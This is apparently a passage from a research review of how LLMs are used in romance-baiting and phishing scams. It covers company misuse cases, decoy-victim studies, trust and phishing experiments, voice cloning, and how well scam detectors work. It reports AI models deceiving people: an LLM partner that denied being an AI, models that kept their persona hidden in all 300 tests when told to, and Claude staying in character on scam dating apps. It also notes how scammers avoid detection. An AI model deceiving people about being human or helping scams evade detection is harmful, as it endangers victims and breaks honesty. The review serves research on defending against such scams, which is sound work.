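The apps' business model also suited an LLM. Users paid for the chat itself by buying in-app coins for more messages and matches, so a clumsy reply cost the studio only one user's next few coins. In a romance-baiting scam, a mistake in the last conversations can cost the scammers tens of thousands of dollars after weeks of work. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this is why only the most skilled people handle extraction. Automation is therefore likely to spread first where a single mistake loses little money, including first contact and the early weeks of trust-building.

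Neither the interviews nor the company cases include a romance-baiting scam that an LLM ran from the first message to the last payment. However, the interviews ended in 2025, and the dating apps were operating in April 2026. The apps show that LLMs can maintain thousands of paid, deceptive relationships at once. The absence of a fully automated investment scam is therefore weaker evidence now than when Gressel and colleagues wrote.

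The cases become more automated over time, from translation in early 2025 to the dating apps in 2026, but typical scams may not have changed at the same rate. Companies have reason to publish what is new, and Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Choosing the most unusual cases each time would produce a similar trend even if most scammers were still using AI only to translate.

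### What the companies' records leave out

An AI company sees only what passes through its own models, and scammers often use models from several companies. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, a small model from another company for suggested replies, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. Anthropic shared the relevant details with the other providers, whose records would have shown only part of the operation. Targets replied on WhatsApp or Telegram, so OpenAI cannot see whether a translated message persuaded anyone unless a worker pasted the reply into ChatGPT.

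Scam requests that look innocent are also hard to detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be harmless or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text or creating a website. A scam worker might ask for a Spanish version of "I made soup today and thought of you," but so might a husband working abroad. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across an account, though a careful worker who only translates may never stand out. Some scammers also try to hide their use of AI. One network told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

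In every case where the table gives a route to discovery, the first clue came from outside the company's models. Two cases began with texts that happened to reach an OpenAI investigator, one with WhatsApp, and one with an independent researcher. A scam network that never happened to text an investigator, and that no other company noticed, was more likely to stay out of the case files. The known cases are probably not a representative sample even of the scammers who used ChatGPT or Claude.

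The two companies' case files probably omit many scam operations. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and all 34 insiders who spoke about AI said ChatGPT was used. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, but that total also covers hacking and covert propaganda. Together, the two companies' files describe only about a dozen scam operations.

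OpenAI has published one figure that gives a rough idea of how often scammers use ChatGPT. It said in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and estimated that this was up to three times more often than scammers used it to run them. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers used it at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI did not say whether it was counting messages, conversations or something else. It can also count only the scam use that it recognises, so the true ratio is probably lower than three to one. The ratio also doesn't measure harm, since one person may check a suspicious text once while a scam worker uses ChatGPT all day on a single victim.

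None of these records covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A scam operation that did this would have no account for a company to ban and would leave no conversations for an investigator to read. The insiders' bosses feared that Chinese AI services would expose them to the government, but running a Chinese open-weight model on a compound's own machines would remove that risk. Bans by OpenAI or Anthropic may push operations toward open-weight models, and the companies' figures would then improve while the scams continued.

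### Decoy victims

A sample that starts with scammers instead of AI accounts avoids part of this problem. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built such a sample for *Victim as a Service* using Chatterbox, a system in which LLMs pose as potential victims. The researchers invented 37 people with jobs, families, hobbies and artificial selfies, and gave them accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The accounts liked and reposted popular content but never wrote to a stranger first.

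When a suspected scammer made contact, a researcher checked the message and chose an opening reply. An LLM then took over. People reviewed the conversation at intervals and approved any selfie or move to WhatsApp. The LLM was given the time of day where its character lived so that it would not say good morning in the evening. It was instructed to act as an eager beginner with money. When a scammer asked for payment, it claimed that the payment method had failed, for example because of a forgotten password, so that the scammer would reveal another account or wallet.

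Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, 4,725 suspected scam accounts made contact, and Chatterbox talked to 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. Scammers asked to move to another app in 63 percent of the conversations. They typically did not mention a cryptocurrency address or payment account until after at least 70 messages.

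The researchers found few clear signs that scammers were using AI. Of 13 audio files, four were cloned clips of Elon Musk's voice, which appeared in two conversations. One scammer seemed to have accidentally pasted an LLM request into the chat, asking it to improve a sentence about liking sincere communication. These counts are minimums because AI-written text usually leaves no trace unless a scammer makes a mistake like this, and the researchers examined only the first frame of each video. Chatterbox also worked only in English and could not take calls, which excluded the face-swapped conversations that insiders described.

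Its scammers were probably a different mix from those in the interviews. Some used "alaye", a code word that Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other and avoid wasting time on a colleague, and the LLM replied that it did not know the word. Others tested whether the persona was fake, and one asked directly whether it was a real person. A fifth of the conversations included a request for a selfie, so scammers, like their victims, now have to work out whether the other person is real.

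Chatterbox also shows what an operation could do with open-weight models. Its simulated victims ran on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2 through a commercial hosting service, and the LLM part cost about $2 a day at peak use. That is hard to reconcile with the insiders' statement that API use cost more than trafficked labour. However, Chatterbox only had to keep a motivated scammer talking, while a scammer's LLM would have to keep a stranger interested for weeks. The $2 also excludes the researchers' time, since a person had to approve at least the first ten exchanges with every scammer.

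## Experiments on people: trust, compliance and recognition

Interviews and company records show that scammers use LLMs, but not whether an LLM wins people's trust as well as a human does. An experiment can test this by having the same volunteers chat with both. Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment that imitated the trust-building stage of a romance-baiting scam.

### A week with two strangers

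The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. In fact, one partner was a person and the other an LLM. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, using only text. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 dropped out because they lacked time or interest. The researchers had recruited the 22 who finished through a university and its networks. They were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, aged 18 to over 65.

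The human and LLM partners both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' manuals and victims' chats, which moved from small talk to personal confidences. The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. The LLM partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. It played a professional in their early thirties, recalled earlier conversations, wrote short, casual messages and sometimes got in touch first. When one participant asked whether it was using AI to answer, it said it was typing between work projects.

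On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements about each partner, such as that they could count on the partner to keep promises. The statements came from established questionnaires on trust in a particular person, trust in online communication, and how connected people feel during conversations. The researchers averaged the ratings into an overall trust score.

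The LLM scored higher on every measure:

| Measure | p-value | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Felt connection | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliability | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Trust in online communication | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people in general trusted both partners equally. The effect size d is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. The paper labels its effect sizes *r*, the usual symbol for a correlation, but the values match the reported p-values only if they are d. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an overall d of 0.64 means that about three in four people trusted the LLM more. After a correction for running five tests, only emotional trust and the overall score would still be statistically significant at the usual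 threshold.

Some of the LLM's lead may come from attentiveness alone. Most participants sent the majority of their messages to the LLM, often 70 to 80 percent, and one called it "a very good listener". Unlike an LLM, people who chat with strangers for work get bored, and this would also be true in a scam compound, where one worker handles dozens of conversations at once.

### Ten installations against four

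The LLM persuaded 46 percent of the 22 participants (10 people) to install an app, while the human partners persuaded 18 percent (4 people). Gressel and colleagues call the LLM's rate significantly higher but report no statistical test. If the figures came from two separate groups of 22, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would give a p-value of about 0.10.

The figures came from the same 22 people, however, so the right test is a paired one, such as the exact McNemar test. It ignores everyone who installed both apps or neither, and compares the number who installed only the LLM's app with the number who installed only the human's. The paper gives only the totals, which fit five possibilities:

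| Installed both apps | Only the LLM's | Only the human's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the LLM's. That could well have happened, since someone who agrees to one such request may be inclined to agree to another, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

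The LLM and the human partners also recommended different apps. The LLM recommended a productivity app. Two days earlier, it had said it was helping a friend improve the app, so installing it was a small favour. The human partners recommended a puzzle app with a different pretext. Some participants may have had more use for a productivity app. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the app.

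Gressel and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study and argue that some of them make the danger look smaller. Their participants were probably more used to digital technology than typical victims, so if an LLM can deceive them, more vulnerable people may be at greater risk. This is plausible, but other features of the study make the danger look larger. Participants had agreed to talk to strangers, had to reply every day, and had reason to think the request was safe because it came within a university study.

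The researchers also point out that their human partners lacked the months of practice and the desperation of a trafficked worker, and so probably performed worse than real scammers. The LLM's lead over an experienced scammer could therefore be smaller or could disappear.

The researchers defend the study's one-week length by arguing that scammers often need to build only enough trust to hand the victim over to senior staff. But a week is too short to show whether an LLM can keep its story straight for three months. The LLM sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and participants accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. They might be less forgiving after many lapses, or when they have $20,000 at stake.

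The 46 percent compliance rate doesn't show how much money scammers would make with an LLM. Suppose 1,000 people answer a wrong-number text. A human scammer keeps 100 of them chatting for a week, and 18 percent of those, or 18 people, do what he asks. An LLM that puts off more people in the first few messages keeps only 30, and 46 percent of those, or about 14 people, comply. The experiment measured only this last step because its participants had to keep chatting. Installing a free app from an official store is also a much smaller commitment than sending savings to an unknown trading site.

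### Phishing emails by LLMs and by people

Experiments with email can include far more people, and participants don't have to reply. In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get the recipient to open a link or reveal information. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient. Researchers send harmless imitations of these messages and count the clicks.

| Study | Recipients | Human-written emails clicked | LLM-written emails clicked |
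|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, personalised | 101 in four groups | 54% | 54% (56% with human help) |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised | 3,410 | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | 4,331 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Heiding and Lermen, older adults | 108 | not tested | 11% |

The even result in the first row comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). A control email drew clicks from 12 percent of its group. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for human and AI emails could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The human experts also had a harder task. They wrote about one cross-disciplinary project that would suit many research interests, while the AI tool tailored its emails to a profile of each target, according to an earlier version of the paper,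 *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

In the largest of these experiments, phishing emails written by a person drew clicks much more often than those written by LLMs. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) describes emails sent to 7,741 employees of a German university. A senior security researcher wrote to 100 employees chosen at random from those with public information online, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Of the 99 emails that arrived, 24 drew a click. The true click rate for such emails is probably between 17 and 34 percent, well above the LLMs' 10 percent, but one skilled author wrote them all.

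The LLMs in this experiment were small open-weight models run on the researchers' own hardware. The researchers regard the 10 percent as a lower bound, and more capable models would probably do better. Earlier studies also give mixed results. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) found that LLM-written and human-written emails performed very similarly when they seemed to come from inside a university. Czybik and colleagues summarise a laboratory experiment with 112 people in which GPT-4's emails drew clicks from up to 44 percent, compared with up to 79 percent for emails by people trained in psychological manipulation.

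No expert could spend seven minutes on each of 100,000 targets, so a scammer's realistic alternative to an LLM-personalised email is a generic one. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by LLM almost tripled the click rate, but the two groups of recipients differed. Personalised emails could go only to people with public information, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Employees with public information were also more likely to click on generic emails. Among them, 5.6 to 7.6 percent clicked on the LLM-written generic email, depending on how much about them was public, and 3.3 to 6.1 percent clicked on the human-written one. Among similar people, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.

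The subject of the emails may explain some of the remaining gap. The generic emails offered a password reset or a survey, while the personalised ones mostly offered things such as conference invitations and research collaborations. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a field experiment with 7,225 undergraduates in which 37.3 percent clicked on an email threatening their course registration, compared with an average of 13.3 percent across eight conditions. A well-chosen pretext can therefore matter as much as personal detail.

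Personal details make a phishing email more convincing only if they are accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that an LLM had written for them. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9 percent of emails that mentioned only their workplace, and in 43.0 percent of those that also used their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Wrong details gave the emails away, as when one participant became suspicious of an email that mentioned lesson plans, which the participant did not write. Participants knew that every email was fake, so the percentages measure what they said they would do, not actual clicks.

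*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared two groups of 35 people. Readers rated LLM-written emails as more realistic than real phishing emails, with average scores of 4.17 and 3.77. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

Czybik and colleagues found that employees with the most public information about them clicked on only 6.3 percent of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the others. The LLMs paraphrased long profiles until few specific details were left. These employees may also be more careful, though they clicked on generic emails nearly as often as everyone else with public information.

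#### Older adults

Older Americans lose large sums to fraud, so they are an obvious group to test. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three AI-written emails. Twelve people (11 percent) clicked a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

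The paper calls the twelve "compromised", although they had only opened a link. The experiment had no human-written emails and no younger participants, so it can't show that AI made the emails more dangerous or that age made people more likely to click. The 11 percent also can't be compared with the 54 percent in Heiding's other experiment, because the emails and recruitment differed. The volunteers knew they were in a study on emails and got several within a few days. Heiding and Lermen think this made them more cautious than usual.

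Most of these experiments measured only clicks, although *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* also recorded whether people entered their login details. Login details are enough for a password thief, but an investment scammer needs the victim to move money, and none of the email experiments tested whether people would.

### Recognising an AI in conversation

After the week of chatting, Gressel and colleagues told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Some had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them had decided their partner was human. The researchers attribute the correct answers to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had explained away. The message revealing the deception may also have helped by describing the AI as designed to build trust, since most participants had trusted the AI more than the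 human partner.

People can also fail to identify an AI when they know that one partner is a machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5, instructed to play a humanlike persona, over the real person 73 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 with the same instructions won 56 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from chance. Of the baseline systems, GPT-4o won 21 percent of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 percent. The ELIZA figure gives an idea of how often people misjudge even a crude program.

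Participants in this test were trying to spot the machine, which scam victims usually aren't, so a scam is easier for an LLM in that respect. But a scam also requires the LLM to maintain the impersonation for weeks, which is harder. The week-long study suggests that it can do so for at least seven days with people who suspect nothing.

More text does not necessarily help people to spot an LLM. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked readers to tell human group discussions from LLM-written ones and found no significant effect of length (p = 0.36). Success seemed to rise up to a length of eight and then fall, but only the result for eight was significant. The finding is relevant to the staged investment groups in OpenAI's case files, but the conversations in the experiment were short, and a victim who stays in such a group for a month has many more chances to notice a contradiction.

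### Recognising a cloned voice or a fake face

Listeners often accept a cloned voice as the person it copies. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial tool, using two short recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11 percent of the time.

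Listeners were somewhat better at deciding whether a single clip was real. Another 300 people correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, where guessing would give 50 percent. The clips averaged about five seconds, and people did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech, so a real phone call might offer more clues than the test.

Other studies differ on how convincing clones are. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 listeners heard a clone as its source speaker about 59 percent of the time and mistook one real speaker for another about 26 percent of the time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that AI voices, unlike some AI-generated faces, do not seem more human than real ones. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large online experiment in English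 and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73 percent of fakes. Barrington and colleagues note that earlier studies with results of 70 to 80 percent did not use the best commercial cloning tools, which may be why Barrington's listeners did worse.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 listeners 16 clips of scam scripts involving bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. People read half the clips, and generic AI voices read the other half. Listeners correctly identified whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5 percent of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the lower score suggests that they heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, though the researchers describe the result as an inability to tell the voices apart. The researchers had written pauses and "um"s into every script, and people reading these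 aloud may have sounded less natural than the software. The study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may not hold for others.

The listeners in these tests did not know the speakers. A mother who gets a call from her "daughter" has heard the real voice for decades and should be harder to fool, but a phone line hides flaws, and a caller who claims to have had a car accident leaves her little time to compare the voices. Research on political speeches suggests that familiarity may help. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people identified fabricated videos of politicians at least 80 percent of the time. In other studies, people did only slightly better than chance on videos of people talking. People do no better than chance on still photographs of faces.

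None of these experiments tested live video calls, where scammers use swapped faces. Unlike someone watching a recording, a person in a live call can ask the other person to turn sideways or stand up. The scammer can also end the call after a minute, as insiders say scammers do.

Recognising the voice may not matter much. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system phoned participants who played employees answering a company's phone and had a mix of public and sensitive information in front of them. Bhatti and colleagues describe the rates at which the system obtained sensitive information as substantial. The information was fictitious, so participants lost nothing by revealing it, and a real employee might have been more careful.

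### Warnings and training

Warning people beforehand seems to reduce clicks on phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues had to tell staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and they cite another experiment in which people who got no such warning clicked more. They conclude that their click rates are probably lower than they would have been without the warning. Even so, one in ten recipients clicked on a personalised email within a few weeks of the warning.

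Training may mainly help people recognise what they have seen before. Two exercises at the same university in 2024 used password-reset emails and had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 percent. A similar email in the new experiment had a click rate of 4.1 percent. The researchers suggest that staff may have learned to spot such templates, although holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the fall. The personalised emails looked different, and more people clicked on them.

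Teaching people to spot fake voices helps only modestly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped slightly, and short training on specific cues helped somewhat more. Such cues also go out of date. Listeners in Bhatti's study took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the AI clips had all of these.

A warning during the scam might work better, because it comes when the victim needs it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested this with 60 people in a simulated voice scam. The half who got a single warning were only slightly more suspicious than the rest (d = 0.25, p = 0.339). The experiment was too small to support the paper's conclusion that a single warning is not enough. With 30 people in each group, it had about a one in six chance of detecting an effect of this size. A reliable test would need about 250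 per group.

Large trials of this kind are feasible. *ShieldUp!* (2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to a scam-awareness game, a set of awareness videos and tips, or an unrelated game. The researchers tested participants before and after, and again 21 days later. The tests included legitimate messages as well as scams, which matters because people who learn to distrust everything will also spot every scam. But a test like this asks people to judge messages from strangers, and by the time a romance-baiting scammer starts taking money, the victim no longer sees the scammer as a stranger.

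Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could test a suspicious contact themselves with tasks that people do better than LLMs, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These puzzles stop working as models improve, and a scam operation can pass any difficult question to a human worker. A correct answer would also show only that a person was involved at that moment, which does not rule out a scam, since most scammers are people.

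## Laboratory tests of automated scam detection

Many people do not recognise a scam in time, so platforms and AI companies also rely on software to detect scams. Gressel and colleagues tested three tools that developers can use to screen a chatbot's messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 messages a day. They also used GPT-4.1 to check that the expected tactics were present, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40 percent of the dialogues. GPT-4.1 also generated 250 tax scams, 250 e-commerce scams (in which the scammer claims to have overpaid and demands the difference back) and 250 ordinary chats.

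The tools scored one message at a time, and a single flagged message counted as a flag for the whole dialogue.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers examined the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and judged every flag mistaken, so their abstract gives a detection rate of 0.0 percent. For example, the OpenAI tool had classified a friendly message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

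The OpenAI tool's flags may help identify scams even if its reasons for flagging are wrong, since it flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues and only one of the ordinary chats. The difference could also come from length, because a dialogue of about 280 messages gives the tool more chances to make a mistake. The 47 flagged dialogues work out to roughly one mistake per 1,350 messages. If the ordinary chats averaged only five or six messages, the same error rate would produce about one flag among them. If they were as long as the scams, the tool was probably reacting to flirtation, which also occurs between honest couples.

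The zeros for OpenAI and Perspective are weak evidence about scam detection in general, because both tools look mainly for toxic language. They did not flag any tax scams either. Llama Guard 3's failure on romance baiting is more informative, because it has a category for non-violent crime and caught most of the explicit scams. The dialogues ended before the extraction stage, so they contained no demand for money. One model also generated all of them on request, and real chats contain links, phone numbers and requests to change apps that might help a filter detect them.

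### Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI

As another safeguard, AI companies train their models to admit to being an AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions from their week-long experiment, which told the model never to reveal that it was an AI. They then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each in separate sessions. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

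Newer models are more likely to disclose by default that they are AI, but a one-sentence instruction can stop most of them. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses questions that about 750 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke when asked how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers gave 17 text models roles, such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion, with no instruction about disclosure. When the question was direct, disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 percent, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 92 percent, GPT-5.1 at 86 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 at 66 percent and GPT-4o at 13 percent. Models disclosed less often in scam-like roles than in customer service roles.

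The researchers then added the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the best text and speech models, and disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had disclosed in nearly 90 percent of cases when it had no role, but fell below 5 percent with the instruction. Similarly, on the dating apps that Anthropic found in 2026, Claude stayed in character in effectively every sampled exchange. Better defaults protect people when a business forgets to label its chatbot, but scammers can override those defaults with their own instructions.

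The safeguard also depends on the victim asking. Only 31 percent of the questions in *RealityTest* were direct. People were less likely to ask directly in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match, and more likely to propose something like a video call. In a scam compound, a worker who pastes replies from an LLM would delete an admission before sending the reply.

### LLMs as scam detectors

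An LLM can also judge whether a message is a scam. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, tested nine models on 2,742 real samples from Reddit, Google Images and paid volunteers. Annotators had labelled 1,295 of them as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain, meaning that even an expert could not decide from the content without more information, such as the sender's address. The uncertain samples, 29 percent of the collection, give an idea of how often the text alone is not enough.

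The best models chose the right label about 65 percent of the time. OpenAI's o1 recognised 92 percent of the scams but only 58 percent of the clean messages, and a third of the messages it called scams were not scams. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a model can catch most scams by calling nearly everything a scam. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, did this, recognising 98.5 percent of the scams but only 1.9 percent of the clean messages.

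Instructions made a large difference to small models. When the researchers added a list of twelve common signs of a scam, the share of clean messages that Llama 3.1 8B recognised rose from 3 to 42 percent, while its detection of scams fell only from 96 to 92 percent. All nine models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on messages that can be judged from their text alone.

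Scores were higher in other tests on narrower collections. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models reached accuracies of 97 and 87 percent. The weaker one, Gemini, wrongly flagged 351 of 1,426 legitimate messages as scams, or about 25 percent, and the other flagged 38. Small models that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples of the task) reached 99 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged only four.

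Labelled examples can also improve detection without further training. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), ChatGPT-4 wrongly flagged 17.2 percent of legitimate messages and missed 7.3 percent of synthetic scams. When it could look up labelled scam messages while judging, it wrongly flagged 3.5 percent and missed 5.8 percent.

### Reading the whole conversation

Romance-baiting scams are hard to detect one message at a time, so some researchers have built detectors that follow the conversation. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) describe one in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*. It combines several LLM components. After the third message, one component summarises the conversation, notes who the sender claims to be and who they seem to be, and sets a threat level. It updates the summary every five messages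 if the threat level is zero and every two if it is high. Another component uses the summary and the latest messages to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam. A separate path checks single messages for suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses.

The researchers tested the system on 150 harmless conversations and 128 scam conversations of eight types, 110 of them real. It flagged 126 of the scams (98.4 percent) and four of the harmless conversations (2.7 percent). The single-message path alone caught 25 percent of the scams. LoveFraud02 is a collection of 83 real romance-fraud chats with a median length of 469 messages. The full system caught all of them, half within six messages, and the single-message path caught about 7 percent.

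Most of the gain comes from giving the LLM the whole conversation, and the elaborate design adds little accuracy. When the same LLM received each complete transcript in a single request, it detected 96.9 percent of the scams in the mixed test, with a false positive rate of 1.3 percent. The summary mainly reduces computation. In LoveFraud02, rereading a long chat from the start every three messages would take about 2.1 million tokens (the word fragments an LLM processes) per conversation, compared with about 94,000 for the summaries.

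The harmless conversations were a much easier test than a platform would face. Of the 150, 135 came from public collections of everyday dialogue, and the researchers wrote the other 15 to resemble scams. The system wrongly flagged four wrong-number chats among those 15 and none of the everyday conversations. In a further test on 76 harmless chats that opened like scams, it flagged five (6.6 percent), including two of ten wrong-number chats.

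LoveFraud02 has no harmless chats, so a program that flagged every stranger who claimed to be an army doctor would also score very well on it. None of these tests included the early weeks of a genuine online romance, which romance-baiting scammers try to imitate. The two scams the system missed in the mixed test were a romance-baiting chat that never reached an investment or payment and a wrong-number chat that stopped after the opening. Both looked much like the trust-building dialogues that Llama Guard failed to detect.

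People do worse than the system on such conversations. When Adnan and colleagues asked 100 people to judge 12 conversations without help, the participants identified the scams 73.5 percent of the time but recognised the harmless conversations as safe only 49.5 percent of the time.

Moderation models such as Llama Guard can also do well on some scams when they score a whole conversation. In *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), the best of four such models, MD-Judge, missed about 4.5 percent of the scam conversations in one dataset.

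#### Intervening before the request

In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested how early LLMs intervene in rental scams. They showed five models synthetic conversations between a renter and someone offering a home, a few messages at a time. Of these conversations, 240 were scams and 60 were legitimate. At up to five points in each one, the model could let the conversation continue, advise the renter to verify something, warn the renter, or stop the conversation. The last three counted as interventions.

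| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in legitimate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

When Claude intervened in a scam, it always did so before the request for documents or money. Llama 3.1 8B intervened more often in legitimate conversations than in scams, so its warnings would have done more harm than good.

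Claude's result also depended on having public information about each property, because the scams typically conflicted with records such as a staff directory or a list of authorised payment services. Claude was weakest when the contact had plausible credentials but no control over that particular property. It intervened in 51 of 60 such cases and correctly identified the problem at the first intervention in only 16. A romance-baiting scammer's invented identity has no comparable records to check against, so the 96 percent probably overstates how well the same model would do in that kind of scam. The scammers' messages were also fixed in advance, whereas a real scammer could answer the renter's doubts.

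### When one conversation in a thousand is a scam

Scams make up a large share of the conversations in most of these tests. They are rare on a real platform, so most flags there can be wrong, as in the earlier example with two thresholds. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is a scam, and a classifier detects 95 percent of scams but also flags 1 percent of legitimate conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 scams and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate conversations, so about 9 percent of its 1,094 flags are correct.

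The published detectors fare worse on this calculation, because their false positive rates are above 1 percent:

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags that would be right at 1 scam in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on housing chats (Xu and colleagues) | 96.3% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Summary-based system on mixed chats (Adnan and colleagues) | 98.4% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
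| The same system, with its false positive rate on scam-like harmless chats | 98.4% | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT-4 with labelled examples (*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*) | 94.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

In Adnan and colleagues' own mixed test, 97 percent of the same detector's flags were correct, because nearly half of the conversations were scams.

If 1 conversation in 1,000 is a scam, a detector that catches 95 percent of scams would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent for half of its flags to be right. None of these tests is large enough to establish such a rate. A detector that made no mistakes on 150 harmless conversations could still have a false positive rate of 2 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 harmless conversations without a mistake.

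A platform can raise the share of correct flags by scanning only conversations with strangers. If 1 in 50 of those conversations is a scam, about two-thirds of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct. This is a good reason not to scan conversations with a user's established contacts, although a scammer may become one.

A second check helps even more if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Another test of the 1,094 flagged conversations, with the same error rates, would keep about 90 of the 95 scams and only 10 of the 999 legitimate conversations, so 90 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But two LLMs that read the same text are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Topcuoglu and colleagues tried every combination of their models, and none beat the best single model. A check on something else, such as how many strangers the account has contacted,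 is more likely to catch the first check's errors.

### Why strong scores shrink outside the test

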